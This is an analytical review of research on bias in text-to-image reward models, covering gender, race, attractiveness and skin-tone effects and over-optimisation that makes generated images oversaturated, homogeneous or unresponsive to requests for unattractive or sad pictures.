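Prompts determine which people a preference dataset can show. Raters may still favour some of those people over others, and a reward model trained on their choices can carry that preference into new images. The audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor found signs of this in web captions, but it couldn't compare otherwise similar images. Three newer studies make more controlled comparisons, and a fourth argues that such comparisons can mislead when the faces are synthetic.

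### Men and women in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first examined the labels. They chose 42 everyday verbs that earlier research had linked to gender or ethnic stereotypes, such as "bake", "fish" and "sweep", and searched HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic for examples featuring them. Three vision-language models then classified the people in the images as men or women and assigned them to one of seven ethnic groups. This left 28,783 examples from HPD v2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

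For gender, Cai and colleagues used only pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman, so it doesn't matter if the dataset contains more men overall. In HPD v2, raters preferred the men for 18 of the 26 verbs that had usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, users preferred the women for 11 of 18 verbs. Cai and colleagues conclude that the two datasets lean in opposite directions.

Neither result is strong. If raters had no gender preference and each verb were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would still happen about 8% of the time (p = 0.08 in a two-sided sign test), and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting verbs also gives every verb equal weight, however many pairs it has, so counting pairs might give a clearer answer. Some choices may reflect the prompt rather than a gender preference, since a user who asks for a queen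 will pick the image with a woman in it.

The ethnicity result is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for White people, who account for 43.3% of the preferences in HPD v2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic. But these figures show a preference for White people only if they exceed White people's share of the images shown. If 50% of the people in HPD v2's images are White, for example, raters preferred other groups.

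### Do reward models learn a gender preference?

A cleaner test gives a reward model images that differ mainly in who is pictured. Cai and colleagues used FLUX, a recent image model, to generate 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnic group and gender. Each reward model then scored the images against a prompt that left out gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The gender gap is the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations.

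They also fine-tuned a video model with each reward model, which scored single frames. They then checked who appeared in videos made from prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. The last column shows their gender scores converted to the share of men.

| Reward model | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original video model) | | 90% |
| Plain CLIP | −0.07 | not used |
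| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

HPS v2.0 and v2.1 are two releases of the HPS v2 reward model. HPS v2.0 was trained on HPD v2, and its gap in favour of men is large and similar for all seven ethnic groups. Plain CLIP, the starting point for both releases and for PickScore, has almost no gap. Training on HPD v2 therefore very probably introduced the preference for men, even though the verb counts are weak evidence of such a preference in the labels.

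There is much less reason to blame Pick-a-Pic's labels for PickScore's slight preference for women, because CLIP's gap was already −0.07 and training moved it by only 0.04. HPS v2.1 was trained on an extended dataset that its makers haven't released, so outsiders can't trace its preference to the labels. A useful check would be whether the verbs for which HPD v2's raters preferred men also have the largest gaps in HPS v2.0.

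The same test gives no evidence that the labels favour White people. Cai and colleagues used a prompt that named neither gender nor ethnicity and converted each reward model's average scores for the seven groups into shares of 100%, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%. HPS v2.0 gave White people 10.1%, the lowest share, and Middle Eastern people 17.4%, the highest. All three reward models gave White people a smaller share than CLIP did. If raters had strongly preferred images of White people, those shares would probably have been larger.

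### What fine-tuning did to the videos

Before tuning, the video model showed men 90% of the time. Tuning with HPS v2.0 raised this share a little, while tuning with HPS v2.1 or PickScore lowered it a lot. Each change was in the direction of the reward model's own bias. Cai and colleagues conclude that a tuned model largely inherits the direction and size of its bias from the reward model.

This experiment supports the direction of the effect well, but not its size. HPS v2.1 has a gap of only −0.10 but moved the share of men by 29 percentage points, while the model trained to favour women has a gap more than seven times as large and moved it by 25. The average gap on FLUX images is evidently a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning will change the share of men.

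The direction of the effect can also differ between training setups. T2V-Turbo is a published video model tuned with HPS v2.1 and two other reward models. Cai and colleagues found that men appeared in about 92% of its videos, up from 88% for the model it was built on. HPS v2.1 on its own had the opposite effect in their experiment, so the other two rewards or some other part of the training must have outweighed it.

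The results on ethnicity in the videos need correcting. The paper defines a group's score as its share of the videos minus one seventh, so no score can be lower than −0.14, but the published table has scores as low as −0.43. The scores for each model add up to zero, which suggests that Cai and colleagues compared each share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared in that model's videos. If so, White people made up about 89% of the people in the original model's videos, 87% after tuning with HPS v2.0, 93% with HPS v2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Tuning with HPS v2.1 probably made the imbalance slightly worse, although the paper describes it as improving the balance for White people. The paper also reports a large drop in Latino representation after this tuning, but the number it gives is a change in a gender score.

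Fine-tuning also made people's perceived gender more consistent within each video. It stayed the same in every sampled frame in 88.5% of the original model's videos, and in 98.3% after fine-tuning with HPS v2.0. Cai and colleagues warn that this makes a bias more persistent. But a change in someone's apparent gender during a video is itself a fault, and fixing it doesn't change how many men and women the model shows.

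#### Deliberately one-sided labels

Cai and colleagues also tested whether different labels could correct the imbalance. They built two new datasets, rather than balancing an existing one, by pairing FLUX images of a man and a woman doing the same thing. They always labelled the woman as the winner in one dataset and the man in the other. Each dataset has 2.94 million of these pairs, covering every pairing of 100 men with 100 women for each combination of 42 verbs and seven ethnic groups, plus about 538,000 pairs from HPD v2.

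The two reward models learned the preferences in their labels, and the resulting videos showed 98% men in one case and 65% in the other. This is good evidence that whoever controls the labels can shift an image or video model's output in either direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could be used to exclude a group deliberately.

It's weaker evidence that developers can reach a chosen balance. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of pairs until the output is even, but they only tried the two extremes, and even with labels that always favoured women, nearly two thirds of the people were still men. They decided against a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the existing imbalance. In theory, though, a score that ignores gender should leave the share of men unchanged at about 90%.

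### Attractive faces get better ratings

Features of a person other than gender and ethnicity can also influence a rating. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied whether people mistake an attractive face for a well-made image. They recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

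The instructions described all four images in each set as AI-generated, but two were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". Mannering and colleagues compared only the two real photographs. Real photographs can't have rendering faults, so a participant who ranks one above the other for quality must be responding to something else.

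In both groups, participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). This is more of a problem for fidelity, which has nothing to do with attractiveness. It is hardly a bias in aesthetic preference, since people may reasonably prefer an attractive face.

The effect was smaller under the fidelity instruction, with p = 0.028 in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, so it would be useful to repeat the study with more people before changing any guidelines based on it. The order of the questions is another weakness. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and someone who has just ranked a face first may rate it as more attractive. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and having a separate group rate attractiveness would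 solve it.

#### A simulated leaderboard

To test whether this could affect a public leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues treated real and generated faces as two competing models and computed Elo ratings from the participants' rankings. From each set of four, they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34, and the generated faces 68. The generated faces' Elo rating was about 124 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

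They then reversed the test, comparing attractive photographs (64 on average) with less attractive generated faces (54). The photographs led by about 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons. This lead was much smaller than the first, but so was the difference in attractiveness.

These figures show what could happen in an extreme case. On a real leaderboard, both models respond to the same prompt, many prompts don't involve a face, and nobody selects the least attractive faces from one model and the most attractive from the other. Mannering and colleagues call the result a potential vulnerability, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard. A developer could still exploit this vulnerability by training a model to make everyone better-looking.

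### Attractiveness in reward models

Mannering and colleagues next tested the reward models on edited versions of 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time, from a list of 40 that included "young", "chubby", "wearing hat" and "attractive". Four random edits per feature for each portrait gave 16,000 images. They used the reward models to score each image with the caption "a photo of a face", then calculated how strongly the score rose with the strength of each edit.

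| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | What its raters were asked |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | For HPD v2, rank mainly by appeal |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Pick the preferred image |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Weigh several qualities and pick the preferred image |
| MPS (trained on MHP) | 0.49 | Score beauty, detail, match to the prompt, and overall |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Put fidelity and harmlessness first |

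For the first four, "attractive" correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature. Neither plain CLIP nor the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor showed this pattern, so PickScore and HPS v2.1 probably learned to favour attractive faces from the human labels.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward has the lowest correlation because its raters' instructions put the least weight on taste. This explanation fits their user study, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting model, its images and its raters. Five reward models are too few to separate these explanations. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, the correlations generally fell, and ImageReward's disappeared.

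An editor that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin, make the person look younger, or produce a cleaner image in one direction than in the other. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five trained on real photographs as well as generated images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both people's ratings of attractiveness in one collection of portraits and a simple attractive-or-not label in CelebA-HQ. These correlations are about half the strongest figure in the table, but they don't depend on editing. Of the 40 features in CelebA-HQ, "attractive" was also by far the best predictor of HPSv3's score.

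#### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction is

new score = *S* + β<sub>0</sub>*A* + β<sub>1</sub>,

where *S* is the original score and *A* is the face's attractiveness as estimated by a separate model. They choose β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> to keep the new score close to the old one while reducing the mutual information between the new score and *A*. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent.

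They tested the correction on images from five image models, using 1,000 images from each to set the two numbers and 9,000 to check the result. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and image model, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

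The correction reduces the score's correlation with *A*, as intended, but this is an easy test. Subtracting the right multiple of *A* from a score will always do this, and the correction and the check use the same estimate of *A*. If image models tend to draw attractive faces more carefully, the correction also removes some of the score's legitimate response to quality. A harder test would be whether people agree with the corrected scores at least as often as with the originals, or whether an image model fine-tuned on the corrected scores stops making everyone more attractive.

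### Following the score through the noise

The correlations show which faces get higher scores, but not what happens when software acts on the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues and Mannering and colleagues both studied this with a technique called ReNO, which searches for better starting noise and leaves the image model's weights alone. It works with models that make an image in a single step:

1. The software draws random noise, and the model turns it into an image.
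2. A reward model scores the image against the prompt.
3. The software calculates how to change each number in the noise to raise the score.
4. It changes the noise slightly in that direction, makes a new image, and repeats.

With ε for the noise, *G* for the image model, *p* for the prompt and *R* for the reward model, each update is

ε ← ε + η∇[*K*(ε) + λ*R*(*G*(ε, *p*), *p*)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise, η is the step size, λ is the weight on the reward, and *K* keeps the noise from becoming too unlike ordinary random noise. Because the image model doesn't change, any consistent drift in the images shows where the score is pushing them. Setting λ to a negative number lowers the score instead, which makes a useful comparison.

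Mannering and colleagues tried this with HPS v2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps, the predicted attractiveness of faces from the image model PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's score rose too, even though the images matched the prompt much less well. The model that estimated attractiveness agrees with human labels only 81% of the time, but its errors couldn't explain such a large change.

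In a smaller run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. This fits the slight preference for women that Cai and colleagues found in HPS v2.1.

#### Sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts describing people doing ordinary things, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They ran 100 steps with each of several reward models, and used a classifier to check the images for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before and after.

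PickScore caused the largest increase in the share of images that the classifier flagged, averaging 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects across three image models. The paper reports these figures as 19% and 7%, but they are differences between the rates before and after, not relative increases. In the worst combination, PickScore with PixArt-α, the increase was 25 points.

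A classifier may flag a woman more readily than a man in the same clothes, which could account for part of the difference. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. The share of bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects, so the difference doesn't come only from bias in the classifier.

The sexualised images of women in Pick-a-Pic are an obvious possible cause, but Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't retrain PickScore without them, so it isn't clear how much they contribute to the effect. Users may also have preferred images with more bare skin when neither image was explicit.

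#### From Black to White

A second experiment tested whether the score changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. Image models asked for "a photo of a doctor" rarely produce a Black woman, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that would produce one. They generated reference images with a full description, then adjusted the noise until the short prompt gave a similar person. They did this for four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then ran ReNO from that noise with the short prompt.

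Each image was classified by comparing its CLIP vector with average vectors for real people who had stated their own race and gender. With both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the subjects first classified as Black ended up classified as White. Among all non-White subjects, the share reclassified as White was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. White subjects were nearly always still classified as White.

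Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the reward models' preferences. The search had pushed the noise towards images the image model rarely makes, so any further change might let it return to the White doctors it usually makes. Two results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. CLIP also moved the noise but changed far fewer people, and when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, Black, Latino and Asian subjects kept their classification more often. But each reward model had its own weight λ, so some may have moved the noise further than others, and the exact percentages don't reliably rank the reward models by bias.

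#### Scores for matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of synthetic images in which the people differ mainly in race and gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". The researchers suggest this could explain why optimisation turns so many people White.

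This conflicts with Cai and colleagues' test, in which both releases of HPS v2 gave White people less than an equal share. The two studies used different image models, prompts and scenes. One of these differences must have a large effect, so neither ranking is likely to be a fixed property of HPS.

The gender gaps also depended on the occupation named in the prompt. Reward models tended to give higher scores to images of men for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and to images of women for jobs that mostly women do. This could happen even if raters had no such preference, because reward models also inherit associations from CLIP and similar models.

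Other researchers have also reported racial and gender bias in reward models, according to Mannering and colleagues, who cite MJ-Bench, a benchmark for these models.

### Could the synthetic faces be the problem?

Most of these tests use generated or edited faces, and an image model may render some people differently from others. For example, it might give dark-skinned people more dramatic lighting, and a reward model that scores dramatic lighting highly would then appear to favour dark skin. Xu (2026) argues in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that such rendering differences have misled researchers about both the direction and the size of the bias.

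Xu compared versions of the same face, making the skin lighter or darker in small steps and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Each face had seven versions, including the original. The test covered 210 real photographs and 54 faces generated by SDXL. Xu used the neutral prompt "a photo" for scorers that need one.

To measure the practical effect, Xu had each scorer pick the best of four candidate images and compared its picks with random ones. The table gives the average change in skin tone, in degrees on a scale dermatologists use. Negative numbers mean darker skin, and a change of 26 degrees is about one step on the common six-step scale of skin types.

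| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPS v2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

The LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin in generated faces, but this preference almost disappeared on real photographs. For those, the predictor and PickScore both gave the original photograph close to the highest score and gave lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu calls this a fidelity preference.

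He then tested whether the penalty depended on skin by making the same change in lightness everywhere except the skin. The penalty was about as large as before for both scorers, so it seems to come from the edit rather than from skin tone itself.

The name "fidelity preference" doesn't fit all four scorers, however. The LAION predictor gave lower scores to every kind of edit Xu tried, but PickScore gave higher scores to heavily blurred photographs. ImageReward gave clearly lower scores only to blurred images, and HPS v2 scored the edited versions very slightly higher than the originals. Xu reports these results and limits the claim to the LAION predictor and PickScore, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

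### Which findings hold up?

Xu's results are a good reason to distrust any claim about skin tone that rests only on generated faces. They are much less informative about race, because a small change in skin lightness leaves hair and facial features the same, so it doesn't turn a photograph of a White man into one of a Black man. Xu makes this point too, and says that the audit neither confirms nor refutes the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

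His method also couldn't detect a preference for one group of people over another, because it compares each edited photograph only with its own original. If a scorer gave every photograph of a White person an extra point, that point would cancel out. Xu did test whether the effect of edits on scores varied between groups, and found a reliable difference only for HPS v2, where the effects were tiny. With about 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

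A preference for fidelity also doesn't explain why optimisation turned Black subjects White. That shift was strongest with HPS and ImageReward, the two scorers for which Xu found no general preference for unedited images. The skin-tone effect on generated faces runs in the opposite direction to the shift, since HPS v2 picked darker skin there.

The finding that those image models drifted towards White subjects therefore still holds, but the explanation that HPS gives White people higher scores in general is much less certain, because the results of Cai and colleagues contradict it.

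The findings about attractiveness are the best supported, partly because the user study and one of the tests of HPSv3 used real photographs. The edited faces are also fairly convincing evidence, because Mannering and colleagues made faces both more and less attractive. A scorer that just penalised edits would lower the scores of both versions, giving a correlation near zero instead of the observed 0.68. The editing may still have produced cleaner images in one direction, so the lower correlation of 0.35 from real photographs is the safer estimate.

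Cai and colleagues measured the gender gaps only on images generated by FLUX, which may have drawn men and women with different lighting or detail. But HPS v2.0 and v2.1 gave opposite results on the same images, and a simple difference in quality would have pushed both scores the same way. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that HPS v2.0 learned a gender preference, although its size might differ with another image model.

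Xu's objection doesn't really apply to the sexualised images, because the evidence there is the generated images themselves. It also matters less for image generation in general. A developer who uses a reward model to pick from SDXL's images is choosing among generated faces, with whatever lighting SDXL gives them. If the score favours one skin tone because of the lighting, users still get that skin tone more often. Real photographs are the better test when the score is used to filter training photographs for a new image model.

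## What happens when an image model is trained hard towards these labels?

Even a small bias in a reward model can have a large effect once a developer trains an image model on its scores. With enough training, the scores can keep rising while the images get worse, a problem known as over-optimisation or, in many papers, reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in scores for images that people judge to be worse or to have unwanted visual patterns.

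### Photographs that became drawings

In 2023, Black and colleagues used DDPO, their reinforcement learning method, to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, using prompts that named 45 common animals. The model's output changed from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings, and the average score for "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63. Scores also rose for animals that weren't in the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects such as toasters, so the model had evidently learned a general style.

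Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork, which may explain the drawings. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor favours realistic pictures, but they mostly compared artworks with each other.

It isn't clear that this was over-optimisation, because a drawing of a wolf isn't necessarily worse than a photograph of one, and Black and colleagues didn't ask people which they preferred. Over-optimisation was clearer with two of their other rewards. When the reward was a large file size, the model eventually produced only noise. When the reward was how well LLaVA's description of the image matched a prompt for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write the number on the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

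For their example images, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. The published images therefore show what a careful developer would get, and longer training could have produced much worse ones.

### The same problem with newer models

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small image model, on several rewards. When the reward was HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the model got worse at showing the right objects in the right arrangement. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the measurements collapsed, and by then the colours had become vivid and oversaturated.

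Using an object detector as the reward had the opposite effect. It produced plain scenes built around one object, which matched the prompt better but had lower aesthetic scores. Combining the two rewards made training more stable, but the images were still oversaturated. All versions produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

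The scores do little to discourage such faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible faults and one without. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, which is no better than guessing, the aesthetic predictor in 42%, and ImageReward in about two thirds. Liang and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between PickScore and technical quality.

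Hong and colleagues' benchmark results are less negative than their conclusions. On the WISE benchmark, training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's score for realism from 0.36 to 0.45, for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30, and for beauty from 0.38 to 0.61. These results presumably come from a version saved before the collapse. Training towards a preference score can therefore improve a weak model for a while, but developers need a check other than that score to know when to stop.

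### Why the images become alike

Over-optimisation can also make a model's images too similar, even if each one looks good. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, each made from different starting noise. The pose and background vary with the original SDXL, but hardly change after it is trained on PickScore.

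They also prove that unrestricted training leads to this result. Suppose a model can make any mix of images for a prompt and is trained only to maximize the average score. Including any image that scores below the best one lowers the average, so the ideal model makes only the best image, whatever noise it starts from.

The proof applies even to a perfect measure of human taste, which would usually still have a single highest-scoring image for each prompt, so better labels alone can't preserve variety. The collapse is inevitable, as Jena and colleagues call it, only if training has no penalty for moving away from the original model and runs to convergence.

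Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how a model gets there. They divide the possible images for a prompt into kinds, such as portraits in warm light and portraits in cold light. If *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of images of kind *k* and *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is their average score, then

d*w*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> − average score of all images).

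Kinds of image that score above average become more common, which raises the average, so other kinds need a higher score to avoid becoming rarer. In the earlier example of warm and cold portraits, the pooled votes gave a score gap of 0.32. If the model starts by making equal numbers of each, 58% of the portraits are warm after one unit of training time, 96% after 10 units and 99.8% after 20. The first two figures match those for β = 1 and β = 0.1 in Diffusion-DPO's formula because, in this simplified picture, training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

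The reward model scores each image separately, so the loss of the cold portraits never lowers any score.

This explains why different starting noise leads to similar images, but not why different prompts do. The likely reason is that reward models give higher scores to some features whatever the prompt asks for. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an oily, over-rendered picture, made for a prompt about minimalism, that people scored low and the reward model scored high. HPS v2.1 in particular tends to push image models towards smooth, glossy pictures. An image model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning one glossy style can raise its scores on almost all of them. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the same drift towards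 favoured styles, compositions and colours.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Jena and colleagues chose 40 complex prompts and made 50 images for each, using the same starting noise for the original and trained models. An image-recognition network converted each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and they compared the two models' vectors in several ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Value for the original model |
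|---|---|---|
| FID | The centre and spread of the two sets of vectors | 0 |
| Recall | How many of the original model's images have a close match among the trained model's | 1 |
| Spectral distance | Only the spread of the two sets | 0 |

Suppose training turns every photograph into a watercolour but keeps all the poses and settings. FID and recall would get worse even though the images vary as much as before. Spectral distance is meant to avoid this. It measures the variance of each set along its main directions, λ<sub>*i*</sub> for one model and μ<sub>*i*</sub> for the other, and adds up the squared differences:

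distance = Σ (λ<sub>*i*</sub> − μ<sub>*i*</sub>)².

All three measures treat the original model as ideal, so they can't show whether it had enough variety in the first place.

Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPS v2, using 50,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Training without a penalty produced images that scored high but varied much less. They tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50. With PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked best at 0.1 and broke down at 10, while SDXL worked well at 10. A developer therefore can't copy a setting from one model to another, and each attempt took 32 hours of processor time on high-end hardware.

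Training on either reward also lowered the CLIP scores, so the images probably matched their prompts less well. Many looked like cartoons even when the prompt included the word "photo". Jena and colleagues also saw more sexual images after training on PickScore than on HPS v2, which agrees with the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

People notice the lack of variety when they see enough images at once. Jena and colleagues showed 36 participants sets of nine images for the same prompt and collected over 1,500 votes. Participants preferred a version that uses the original model for the early denoising steps, for both variety and quality. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the finished images, which may be why the early steps matter.

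Chen and colleagues' benchmark, DivGenBench, tests whether a model can produce variety on request, using 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for particular identities, styles, layouts and tones. If a model makes similar astronauts by default, users can get the variety back by writing longer prompts, but only if the model still follows them.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such requests directly in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They took 300 captions from COCO and 12 image aspects from VisionReward's checklist, such as lighting, detail and emotion. For each caption, they picked two to four aspects at random and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for what VisionReward's guidelines describe as bad. A rewritten prompt might ask for poor lighting, clashing colours or broken-looking objects.

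Ten image models each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Another model, Qwen3-VL, judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better, and its ratings agreed well with those of human checkers (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Guo and colleagues then removed the ties and gave the remaining pairs, with the rewritten prompt, to the reward models.

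| Scorer | Whose preferences it learned | Chose the picture that fitted worse |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Nobody's | 3.5% |
| CLIP | Nobody's | 8.7% |
| PickScore | Users judging their own prompts | 14.9% |
| HPS | Users judging their own prompts | 16.5% |
| ImageReward | Hired raters | 23.8% |
| MPS | Hired raters | 29.4% |
| HPS v2.1 | Hired raters | 43.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly hired raters | 61.9% |

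The published F1 scores imply that the picture made from the rewritten prompt was the better fit in at least 88% of pairs. So when HPSv3 picked the wrong picture, it was usually a conventional one that didn't match the request.

CLIP and BLIP, which were never trained on preferences, did best, so the rewritten prompts weren't too complicated for models of this kind. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training caused the failures. They also say that reward models do very poorly on this task. That is true of HPSv3 and HPS v2.1 but hardly of PickScore, which was right 85% of the time. GPT-5-Chat, a much larger general model, did no better than PickScore, partly because its ties counted as choices of the conventional picture.

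The order of the table suggests a more specific cause. The two reward models trained on users' own choices made fewer mistakes than the four trained wholly or mostly on hired raters' labels. The instructions for several of the hired raters' datasets limited how much weight raters should give the prompt, and HPDv3 also kept only pairs on which annotators largely agreed. Guo and colleagues' results are what one would expect if the instructions were responsible, but a comparison of six reward models with different designs can't prove it.

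#### Do the image models comply?

Guo and colleagues compared HPSv3's scores for each image model's two pictures, using the original caption for both, to measure how far the model changed its output. If a model makes an unattractive picture on request, that picture should score much lower.

| Image model | What its developers trained it towards | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | Probably general appeal | 3.2 |
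| DanceFlux (from FLUX Dev) | HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux (from FLUX Dev) | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| FLUX Krea (from a rawer FLUX) | Its own team's taste | 4.4 |
| SDXL | | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General appeal | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | Following prompts | 4.9 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | PickScore | 2.8 |
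| Nano Banana (Google) | | 9.4 |

In about 64% of the pairs in DanceFlux, the clearest case, the picture made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture made from the ordinary caption did.

The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are more mixed. Training on PickScore nearly halved the fall in score, but it didn't significantly reduce how often the model made a better-fitting picture when asked (p = 0.57). The trained model seems to have followed the requests about as often, but less fully. Playground followed them less often than SDXL, even though its score fell slightly more.

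#### Sad and angry faces

Few people ask for broken-looking objects, but many want pictures of sad people. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then used Nano Banana to change their expressions to anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

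The happy pictures were always the originals and the others were always edits, so a scorer that penalises editing would give a similar result. Xu found such a penalty in PickScore and the LAION predictor but not in HPS v2, and didn't test HPSv3. Editing originally sad faces to look happy would settle whether the editing explains the result.

A second test doesn't have this problem. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion and used BLIP to score how clearly each generated face showed it. FLUX Dev scored about 0.5 for all four emotions. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.36 for sad, 0.33 for fearful and 0.27 for angry ones. BLIP measures expressions only roughly, but it scored both models the same way, so further training probably did make DanceFlux worse at negative emotions.

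#### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on real images. They searched AVA for photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and kept 2,928. For each, an image model made a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the unusual style, and gave the clean one 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For pictures that imitate worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

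Some of this gap may arise because HPSv3 scores generated images higher than amateur photographs in general. Running the same comparison on ordinary AVA photographs would show how much. But Guo and colleagues report that the gap stays large when Nano Banana or GPT-Image generates the unattractive pictures.

About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset, with captions written by a model, scored an average of 5.86 on HPSv3. That would have put them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image models in August 2025. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated images often score between 10 and 15.

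This is their most striking result but also one of the weakest. The leaderboard scores are for different prompts, so they can't be reliably compared with the paintings' scores. Guo and colleagues point out that BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the content was recognisable. But HPSv3 is built on a different model, and BLIP's success doesn't show that HPSv3 could recognise the content too. Even so, a high HPSv3 score is a poor measure of artistic value.

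### Does average taste take control away from users?

Guo and colleagues use these results to argue that training towards a universal taste takes control away from users. Their first claim, that reward models learn an average taste which may match no individual's, is well supported. The training pools many people's votes, and the average doesn't represent everyone, since nearly 89% of HPDv3's annotators were between 18 and 40.

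Guo and colleagues claim that image models trained towards average taste override explicit requests. DanceFlux clearly does, but the extent of the problem depends on the reward and the training. Guo and colleagues also say that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both attractive and deliberately unattractive pictures well. Overriding requests is therefore avoidable, which supports their case for changing the training but weakens any claim that popular taste and user control must conflict.

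They conclude from this that users lose control. Someone who asks for an angry face and gets a calm one has lost some control over that picture. How much this matters depends on whether she can switch to another model and whether she realizes that the training, not her wording, caused the mismatch.

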